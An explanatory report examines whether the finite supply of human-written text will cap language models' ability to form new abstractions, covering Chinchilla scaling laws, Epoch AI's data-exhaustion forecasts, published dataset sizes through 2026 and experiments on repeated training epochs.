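# How limited training data may cap AI systems' capacity to form new abstractions

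## The claim that scarce data limits new abstractions, and how to test it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write by predicting text. Nearly everything they learn at first comes from text that people wrote, and developers have tended to use more of it with each generation of models. The supply is finite, and some researchers and commentators expect AI progress to slow when it runs out. A stronger version of this view is that without fresh human text, models will stop forming abstractions, the concepts and rules that cover many particular cases and carry over to new ones. Researchers have measured fairly carefully how data affects prediction, but applying their results to concepts requires an assumption about where concepts come from.

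### How a language model learns from text

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word. The model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the developers have a base model. They usually train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds.

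The loss measures a model's error in pretraining. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is zero if that probability was 1 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Researchers average the loss over text kept out of training, because a model can do well on familiar passages by memorising them. A model overfits when it learns the particulars of its training data so closely that its predictions on new text get worse. Generalisation is good performance on cases absent from the training data.

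Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, because each parameter is used in roughly two operations per token to make the prediction and four more to calculate how to correct the parameters.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can spend it on a bigger model or on more text. Early work favoured the bigger model: given ten times the compute, it advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

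$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss, L, as the sum of three parts. E is the part that no model can remove, because the next word in a human sentence is never fully predictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by its limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

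The experiments suggested that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Under equal scaling, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as many tokens.

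The rule has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found three possible readings of the original parameter counts, differing by as much as 15.2%, and the best ratio stayed near 20 under all of them. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 to 1 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers who want a small model that is cheap to run deliberately go far above it. Developers can therefore use up text faster than the rule implies.

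### What a cap on data does to the formula

Suppose a developer has used all the text there is. D can no longer grow, and extra compute can go only into N. As N rises, A/N^a shrinks towards zero, but B/D^b stays where it was. No model size removes it. With the published constants the data term is about 0.09 at 10 trillion tokens and 0.03 at 400 trillion, the latter being of the same order as Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text. Putting both amounts through the formula gives these losses:

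| Parameters | Loss with 10 trillion tokens | Loss with 400 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.87 | 1.81 |
| 500 billion | 1.83 | 1.77 |
| 20 trillion | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| Unlimited | 1.78 | 1.72 |

A model with 500 billion parameters trained on the larger dataset does better than an infinitely large model trained on the smaller one, so data caps what adding parameters can achieve. But the effect is modest. Removing a data term of 0.09 entirely would raise the probability that the model gives to the right token by about 10% on (geometric) average, and forty times as much text would give only about two thirds of that gain.

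Even these figures may be too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding b to 0.28 had added to the error. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the original paper's own rule; the new ones imply about 20. The new fit has B = 2,085 and b = 0.366, which puts the data term at about 0.037 for 10 trillion tokens and just under 0.01 for 400 trillion. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a separate fit on different web text, with an exponent of 0.353 and almost the same values for the data term. Part of the difference from the original figures arises because the 2024 fit has a higher E, 1.82, so some of the loss attributed to missing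 data in the first fit is counted as unlearnable.

All of these numbers lie far outside the range of the experiments. Ten trillion tokens is 20 times the largest dataset behind the original fit, and 400 trillion is 800 times. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) checked the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. The general argument still holds, because any formula with a separate data term has a floor on loss when data stops growing. But the height of that floor is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

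The floor also depends on the training method and the kind of text. B and b summarise how much one method learned from each token, so a more data-efficient method would have different constants and a lower floor for the same D. The formula assumes that every token is new and has no term for overfitting, so it cannot be applied unchanged when a developer trains on the same text many times.

### Three senses of "new"

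An abstraction applies to more cases than a stored fact does. A model that has learned the rule for addition, rather than memorised the answers to a thousand sums, can do sums nobody has written down. A test for an abstraction therefore has to use cases unlike those in training. Asking the model to state the rule is not enough, because it could have memorised the statement from a textbook.

Whether a shortage of text would prevent *new* abstractions depends on what they are new to.

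A concept can be new to a model even though its training data contains examples of it, as with a rare disease that has only a few dozen published case reports. Scarce data can then limit learning directly, because the model has too few examples. In 10 trillion tokens, a concept that turns up once per billion tokens appears 10,000 times, which is probably plenty. If it turns up once per trillion, it appears only ten times, and a model may memorise those ten instances without finding what they have in common. More human text would help if it contained more instances of the concept, and more varied ones.

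A concept can also be a new combination of ones the model has already learned. No dataset could cover every combination, since ten thousand concepts make about 50 million pairs and over 160 billion triples, and people have written about very few of them. Forming new combinations therefore depends on whether the model learned the parts in a form it can separate from their usual contexts and recombine. Scarce data would then limit new abstractions indirectly, because a concept seen in too few contexts would stay tied to them.

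A concept can also be absent from all human text. If models could get concepts only by finding them in text, no amount of text would give them one that nobody had written down, so running out of text would make no difference. If they can also get concepts by trying things and checking the results, or by noticing a regularity in published measurements that no person had noticed, then the supply of text matters mainly as a starting point. A shortage of text therefore gives the least support to the most alarming-sounding version of the claim, which is that AI will have no original ideas because the internet has run out.

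It is hard to tell whether a concept is absent from a body of text or is a combination of ideas already in it. In 1800 no one had published the theory of natural selection, but animal breeding, fossils and Malthus's argument about population had all been written about, and one could call Darwin's idea a combination of those. A workable rule is to count a concept as absent if no earlier text states it and it explains cases that none of its ingredients explains alone. Applying this rule to a model requires knowing what was in its training data, which is hard to establish for trillions of tokens.

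### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case for a limit has five steps, and each can fail separately.

1. Human text is finite, and training will use it up. This would be wrong if the stock grew as fast as developers' datasets, or if they found large usable collections outside the public web.

2. Substitutes are worth less than fresh human text. The candidates are further passes over old text, synthetic data (text that a model writes) and the experience that a model generates for itself in reinforcement learning. To refute this step, an experimenter could train two models with equal compute, one on fresh text and one on a substitute, and find no difference on held-out text or on tasks. The result would have to persist as the amount of the substitute grew, since a substitute can match fresh text at first and fade later.

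3. The loss stops falling. The observation against it would be a series of base models whose loss kept falling while their developers' supply of fresh text stayed flat. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time (perplexity is the exponential of loss), as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* (2026), and such figures make this testable in principle.

4. Concept formation stops with it. This step would fail if a model acquired a general rule after its loss had levelled off, or if two models had equal loss and only one of them had the concept.

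5. Growth in capability slows. Against this would count capability that went on rising at its old pace, or faster, after fresh text had become short.

The argument depends mostly on the step from loss to concepts, which the Chinchilla formula does not support. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens require no deep idea. Suppose a concept matters for one token in a million, and grasping it raises the probability a model gives the right token there from one in a thousand to one in two. The loss on those tokens falls by 6.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.000006, too little to notice on a graph. A model could therefore gain many such concepts while its loss looked flat. It could also lower its loss by remembering more names and dates, without forming any new concept.

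Gains that developers made while they still had unused text are not evidence against the last step of the argument. A slowdown would not prove the argument right either, because the rising price of compute could cause one without any shortage of data.

### Who holds the view, and who rejects it

The best-known statement comes from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He said that compute keeps growing but "we have but one internet". He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said the field had reached peak data.

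The quoted passage covers the finite supply of data and the end of one method, but not a halt in progress. Sutskever also believed that existing data could take AI further, according to The Verge's report *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*. An outline of the lecture, *Ilya Sutskever full talk at NeurIPS 2024 Vancouver 15122024*, has a section on agents and synthetic data and lists superintelligence as what comes after pretraining. The quoted passage also doesn't mention abstractions. The closest mention is in commentary by the news site The Decoder, which noted that people can copy data files, unlike oil, and took the worry to be about the knowledge and insights a model can extract from them.

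Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) came to a similar position in its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream* (10 November 2026). Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports the panel's view that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years but is now short of new, high-quality data, and that compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The last of its 12 takeaways, reproduced in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that five more years at the current pace should surprise people as much as the previous five did, so the panel is not forecasting stagnation.

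Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* goes further than either and suggests that what looks like exponential growth in capability may be approaching a "structural ceiling" as human-written text runs out. This is close to the full argument, but it too does not address how concepts form.

Sources that flatly reject the claim mostly dispute its conclusion. The first finding of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey from the same institute that houses AI100, begins "AI capability is not plateauing." It cites SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which scores rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year. Mowshowitz, writing in December 2026 after a run of AI discoveries in cryptography, argues that anyone who confines AI to a fixed list of achievements "is reasoning from a bad premise", and expects abilities that nobody thought of in advance. Neither source discusses the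 supply of text in making these points, and if developers still had fresh text to use while benchmark scores rose, the rise would be weak evidence about what happens without it. These points do put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the slowdown has already begun.

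## Epoch AI's forecast of when human-written text runs out

How soon developers run short of fresh text depends on how much text exists and how fast their training datasets grow. The best-known estimate of both comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. A June 2024 rewrite of the paper moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

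Epoch AI defines running out as the point when the largest training run uses as many tokens as the usable stock of human-written text contains. Developers could still train later models on that text, but they would have no more of it to add if they wanted a bigger dataset.

### Counting the text on the web

The 2024 estimate of supply multiplies the number of web pages by the bytes of text on an average page and the number of tokens per byte. (A byte is roughly one English letter.)

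Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured the share of pages in a large web sample that contained each one, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word occurs on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, but the estimates varied widely from word to word, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. They used Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page.

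Epoch AI estimated the amount of text per page from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training datasets come from. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes.

| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
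| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The whole web includes pages that search engines cannot reach, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. It used statistics from large platforms to estimate that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. It then assumed that each user had written the same amount in each earlier year, and added up the yearly totals. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the indexed web.

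The growth of the web is hard to measure. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because 2% to 16% of links stop working each year or because Google limits the index to save money. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web grows 0 to 10% a year, far more slowly than training datasets.

### How much of the text is usable

Much of the web is poor training material, such as adverts, spam and near-copies of other pages. Developers delete duplicates and then filter what remains. There is no agreed measure of data quality, so Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another if training on an equal amount of its data produces a better model.

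Epoch AI relied on two experiments from 2023. The RefinedWeb team, which built a dataset of 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, showed that carefully filtered web text could beat hand-picked collections. Marion and colleagues got their best model by discarding half of an already filtered and deduplicated dataset, which left about 10% of the original text. Adding the discarded text back seemed to help no more than repeating the best 10%. Epoch AI therefore concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

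Developers can also train on the same text several times. In experiments with repeated text, the estimated maximum gain was 3 to 15 times the original amount. Villalobos and colleagues narrowed that range to 3 to 5, because a gain of 15 would take far more passes than the one to four developers usually make.

The two adjustments roughly cancel out. Keeping 10% and multiplying by three leaves 30% of the raw count, while keeping 40% and multiplying by five doubles it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the adjusted stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

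That total is effective data, which includes repeated training on the same text. The amount of distinct text is several times smaller, and repetition adds no new examples of a rare concept.

### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training data in two ways and gave them equal weight. For the first, they extrapolated from about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 by fitting a line to the logarithm of dataset size. They found that datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 3.0. The largest datasets of early 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, so if this trend continued, the largest would pass 1,000 trillion before the end of the decade.

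The other way started from compute. Training takes about C = 6ND FLOP, and the Chinchilla rule sets D at 20N. Replacing N with D/20 gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 410 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI expects developers to exhaust the stock of human-written text at about that level of compute. Its projection of training compute follows the historical trend until around 2030, then slows because chips, electricity and money limit how fast compute can grow.

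Both dates come sooner if developers overtrain, which means training small models on extra text so that they take less compute to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. With the same training compute, the dataset grows by the square root of that factor, about 2.2, and the model shrinks by the same amount. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of about 11, and the 8-billion version by a factor of almost 100.

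### A worked estimate

Epoch AI's central estimates are 250 billion indexed web pages, 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, which together give about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion because Epoch AI simulated the whole range of each input instead of multiplying the middle values. If filtering keeps a quarter of the 440 trillion tokens and repetition makes the remainder worth four times as much, the usable stock is again 440 trillion.

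Demand starts at 10 trillion tokens at the beginning of 2024 and grows 2.4 times a year, so the number of years until it reaches the stock is

$$t = \frac{\ln(440/10)}{\ln 2.4} \approx 4.3$$

This puts the date in 2028. Changing one input at a time, mostly to the ends of its published range, gives the following dates.

| Input | Central value | Changed to | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 250 billion | 100 billion or 1,200 billion | 2027.3 or 2030.1 |
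| Growth of datasets per year | 2.4 times | 3.0 or 1.9 times | 2027.4 or 2030.1 |
| Share of text kept | 25% | 10% or 40% | 2027.3 or 2028.9 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 or 2 | 2028.1 or 2029.1 |
| Gain from repetition | 4 times | 3 or 5 times | 2028.0 or 2028.6 |
| Bytes per page | 7,000 | 6,100 or 8,200 | 2028.2 or 2028.5 |
| Overtraining | none | 100 or 5 times | 2025.7 or 2027.4 |

The forecast date depends most on the number of pages and the growth of datasets. Varying either across its range moves the date by almost three years, and extreme overtraining brings it forward by nearly as much.

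Because demand grows so fast, twice as much text would delay the date when text runs out by less than ten months, and ten times as much would delay it by 2.6 years. A lower growth rate has a larger effect, because it applies every year. If datasets grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the date would move to 2033.

Even on the forecast's own assumptions, progress would not stop on that date, because developers could still add parameters with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated from the Chinchilla formula that this could match the gain from up to a hundredfold increase in compute under normal scaling, though it would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They expected it to keep progress going, at a slowing pace, for another three to six years. Paying people to write more seemed hopeless to them because ten million people typing eight hours a day would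 produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Why the first forecast gave an earlier date

The 2022 version made separate forecasts for high-quality and low-quality text. The median date for high-quality text to run out was 2024 under both projections of demand. The two projections gave medians of 2032 and 2040 for low-quality text, and 2046 and 2039 for images. The intervals were about two years wide for high-quality text and much wider for low-quality text and images. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Epoch estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of AI by 2040, based on a poll of its staff.

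*Will We Have Enough Data?*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the figures behind the early date. The stock of high-quality text was 1 to 10 trillion words and grew by 4% to 5% a year. The largest high-quality datasets already held about a trillion words and would have to double every 11 to 21 months to keep up with demand.

The forecast date moved from 2024 to 2028 mostly because Villalobos and colleagues changed their minds about which text was usable. They had modelled high-quality data as a roughly even mix of web text and curated material such as books and scientific papers, which came to about 10 trillion tokens. The RefinedWeb result suggested that filtered web text could be just as good as curated material, and this raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised it another two to five times. With training datasets growing 2.4 times a year, the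 first change delays the date by 1.8 years and the second by 0.8 to 1.8 years.

As the first forecast predicted, datasets passed 10 trillion tokens in 2024, when Meta released Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion. But 10 trillion was not a limit, because developers had a much larger supply of usable web text. The 2024 estimate could also be too high or too low, because its figure for the share of text that is usable rests on very few experiments. Those experiments measured average performance, so a filter could have scored well even if it discarded the only good explanation of some obscure idea.

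### Dataset sizes up to late 2026

For a year after the second version appeared, the largest published datasets grew almost exactly as it had predicted. The table uses dataset sizes from Epoch AI's database for models up to August 2025, and from developers' reports and news coverage for later models.

| Model | Developer | Released | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
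| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 | Motif | August 2026 | 12.5 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 8.2 |

From Llama 3 to Qwen3, the largest training dataset grew 2.4 times in a year. Then growth stopped, at least among developers who publish their numbers. The Decoder reports 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's larger V4 model and 32 trillion for the smaller one, while DeepSeek itself says "more than 32T" for both. If the earlier growth had continued, the largest dataset in April 2026 would have held about 86 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 used about as much data as DeepSeek V4. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot started with a model already trained on about 16 trillion tokens and trained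 it on another 15 trillion, which included images or other media.

Epoch AI's database lists one far larger figure, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, so the 150 trillion may have been estimated from compute. The larger figure is weak evidence that anyone has used that much text.

These counts are also just roughly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a way of splitting text into tokens that can each span several words, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' methods. The 8.2 trillion in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) include code and synthetic data as well as web pages and books. Published totals therefore tend to overstate how much human text a model was trained on.

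The flat numbers have at least two possible explanations. One is that developers needed less new text because they moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* says that DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, from which it generated trillions of tokens of its own. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor.

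The other explanation is that good text had already become hard to find. Between 10% and 40% of Common Crawl is 13 to 52 trillion tokens, and the largest published datasets fall in the middle of that range. A developer who relies on this free archive may have little good text left to add, even though the indexed web contains several times more. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and both may be.

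OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the size of their datasets secret, so the best evidence of their size is training compute. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about five times a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of that size would need about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the stock. A run with a hundred times more compute would need the whole stock, and at the current growth rate compute would reach that level in just under three years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so this again gives 2028. The calculation assumes that all of the compute goes into pretraining, but a growing share goes to other uses.

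Published datasets suggest a later date. If they grew from DeepSeek V4's 33 trillion tokens at their earlier rate, a factor of 2.4 a year, they would reach 440 trillion in 2029. At the average rate since Llama 3, a factor of about 1.5 a year, they would reach that size at the end of 2032.

Epoch AI's own update, *AI in 2030*, pointed in the opposite direction. It estimated that datasets were growing by a factor of 2.7 a year and that the stock of text was 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, so developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027. With a few weeks of 2026 left, no published dataset comes close to 100 trillion tokens. In the same report, Epoch AI did not expect a shortage of text to stop AI from scaling before 2030, since developers could turn to images, video and synthetic data. None of the ten latest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from September to November 2026,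 revises the forecast.

The forecast's central estimate is that the indexed web holds about 110 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, and the largest published dataset is a third of that size. These figures don't support Elon Musk's claim that AI developers have already exhausted all human data, which OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* also disputes. Educating Silicon (2024) independently estimated that developers could reach 40 to 90 trillion tokens of English by crawling more of the web and collecting text from sources that are harder to use. This is consistent with the forecast, because English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl, and 45% of 110 trillion is about 50 trillion.

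### Private text

The largest stores of unused text are private. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens, Twitter 17 trillion and Instagram 8 trillion. They divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic and averaged the results to estimate a total of 760 trillion tokens for all such platforms. They expected the total to be right only to within a factor of ten.

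Messages and email contain even more text. Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and Epoch AI calculated from this a stock of more than 1,000 trillion tokens. It seems to have mistakenly converted an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, the average should be about 7 tokens, which would raise the total by more than half. Educating Silicon estimated 650 trillion tokens for stored instant messages and 1,200 trillion for stored email.

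Adding text from private platforms and messages to the indexed web would delay the forecast date by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues also doubted that developers would get to use this text, because training on it would gravely violate people's privacy, its quality is probably lower than that of web pages, and it is split among competing companies. Fortune (2024) reported that companies were already paying for text from Reddit and news publishers, and that a shortage could push them towards private emails and messages.

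### Other languages

The forecast's worldwide total combines languages with very different amounts of text. Estimates of the English share of the web range from 20% to 59%. If the true share is 20% and Common Crawl overrepresents English, the web could hold up to 2.25 times as much text as the forecast assumes, which would delay the date when text runs out by 11 months. Epoch AI's researchers suspected this bias because most new internet users live outside the West.

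Chinese text is probably the clearest example of what the method misses. Google's search engine has been blocked in mainland China for years, and much Chinese writing is in apps such as WeChat that outside search engines cannot read. Chinese companies with access to that text may have a larger supply than the forecast implies, while everyone else has a smaller one.

Text is already scarce for languages with few speakers online. A language with 1% of the web's text would have about 1.1 trillion usable tokens, fewer than Chinchilla was trained on in 2022. Its speakers depend on models applying what they learned from English or Chinese. This works only if a model has learned concepts that aren't tied to the words of one language, which can't be determined from a token count.

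### Sites that refuse crawlers or charge for access

The forecast counts every page that Google can find, but AI developers may not be allowed to use all of them. Many sites allow Google's search crawler, which brings them visitors, but block crawlers that collect training data. In January 2026, the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 reported in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* that much of the remaining good text is restricted by copyright or expensive, and cited the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. DeepSeek states that it trains on licensed data as well as public data.

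There is no good measurement of how much text developers have lost in this way. If half of the usable web became off-limits, the forecast date would move forward by just under ten months, so restrictions would have to be very widespread to change the forecast much. They could still do more damage than one would expect from the number of tokens lost, because the sites that charge for access tend to have carefully edited text.

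People may also be writing less of the most useful text. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, new questions fell from over 200,000 a month to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), also describes a study of 24,304 active contributors, which found that the most skilled were more likely to leave. The loss in tokens is negligible, probably a few billion a year at most. But such pages explain new problems and their solutions, often with other programmers' corrections, and a model that has to learn a new programming tool cannot replace them with a billion tokens of product reviews.

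Machine-written text makes the supply of human writing on the web look larger than it is. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), a blog post, cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship. Villalobos and colleagues excluded such text from their model of how much internet users write, and developers now have to filter it out of the pages they collect. DeepSeek, for example, removed "batched auto-generated and templated content" when it prepared the data for V4.

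### Images and video

Estimating the stock of images and video requires deciding how many text tokens an image is worth. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30, a compromise between about 3, based on how much information an image adds, and the hundreds of tokens that image software usually produces per image. People take perhaps a couple of trillion pictures a year, so ten years of pictures comes to a few hundred trillion tokens.

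Epoch AI counted each second of video as one image. It derived the total of 1,350 trillion tokens from YouTube, which receives about a trillion seconds of video a year and accounts for 7% of internet traffic. Its stated inputs give about three times as much, since ten years of YouTube at 30 tokens a second is 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion it reports. But it notes that the useful part of a video may be mostly speech, which contains no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second.

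They concluded that there were too few images and videos to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI was more optimistic in *AI in 2030*. Based on existing image software, it calculated that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more, enough for pretraining datasets to keep growing until 2030. This would require the data to improve valuable abilities as much as text does, and Epoch AI noted that models still failed visual questions easier than the written ones they could answer.

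How many tokens a picture is worth also depends on what the model is meant to learn from it. A film of someone folding a shirt teaches little about law or chemistry, but it shows how cloth moves in more detail than anybody has written down. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that children become intelligent through contact with the physical world and not by reading trillions of words, according to 아시아경제. If LeCun is right, video could supply some concepts that no amount of extra text would.

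## Experiments that train repeatedly on the same text

A developer with no fresh text left can train on the old text again. Before 2023, developers trained most large language models for only one pass over the data, and some researchers advised against a second. Later experiments showed that a few extra passes are nearly as good as fresh text. Many extra passes make a model worse, although better training methods can delay this and get more out of the same text.

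### The value of a repeated token

The best-known experiments are in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues presented in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens from C4, a filtered web dataset. In the main comparison, all models of a given size used the same compute, and only the amount of distinct text varied. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, processed 178 billion tokens in every run. In one run, no text was repeated. In others, the model made two passes over 88 billion tokens, four over 44 billion, and so on, up to 44 passes over 4 billion.

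After four epochs, a model's loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher than with fresh text. A model half that size did about as well on 19 language tasks with four epochs as with one. With 44 epochs, the loss started to rise partway through training.

To summarise the runs, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the D in the Chinchilla formula with effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. They assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives, to a good approximation,

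$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), and R* is a constant, which they estimated at 15.39. With that value, each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. As R grows, the exponential shrinks towards zero and D' approaches U(1 + R*), so repetition can never make a dataset worth more than 16.4 times its size. For a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives these values:

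| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data | Value of the last epoch compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 106 trillion | 39% |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 152 trillion | 8% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 164 trillion | 0% |

Training for four epochs seems to work almost as well as training on fresh data, partly because the loss depends only weakly on the amount of data. By this formula, four epochs are equivalent to 7% fewer than 40 trillion fresh tokens. That shortfall raises the data term by only 2.5%, and the data term is a small part of the loss.

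Muennighoff and colleagues modelled extra parameters in the same way as repeated data, with a constant of 5.3. Because this is lower than the 15.39 for repeated data, the formula favours smaller models trained for more epochs. They tested this with 25 billion distinct tokens and a fixed amount of compute. A model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, reached a loss of 2.359. The model that the Chinchilla rule recommended, with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs, reached 2.376.

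### Unlimited compute and 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get when the amount of text is fixed but compute is unlimited. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. The largest had seven parameters per token, 140 times the ratio given by the Chinchilla rule.

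The researchers began with the standard approach of adding epochs and parameters. Both lowered the loss on held-out text at first, but then it rose. Even with the best number of epochs for each model size, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75. The models had overfitted by memorising the exact wording of their training text.

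Weight decay makes memorising harder. At every update, the training program shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up. A pattern that recurs in many passages does this more often than the details of a single passage. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues tuned it together with the number of epochs and the size of each update, and the best value was 3.2 for their two largest models, about 30 times the usual setting. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, following the formula

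$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with N in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43. The prediction rests on only four model sizes, but training with different random seeds changed it by at most 0.02.

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, does better. Kim and colleagues used models with 300 million parameters that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. Three of them together beat 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. With the settings that were best for a single model, an unlimited number of them would reach 3.34. Giving each model more epochs and less weight decay lowered that limit to 3.27, even though each model overfitted more. Separately trained models overfit in different ways, so averaging cancels many of their errors.

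Kim and colleagues suggest an explanation based on earlier theory. When several features of the data are each enough to make a prediction, a single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. If this is true of language, a single model fails to learn some patterns in its training text. A shortage of fresh text would then be less of a limit than it seems, because current methods don't learn everything they could from the text already available.

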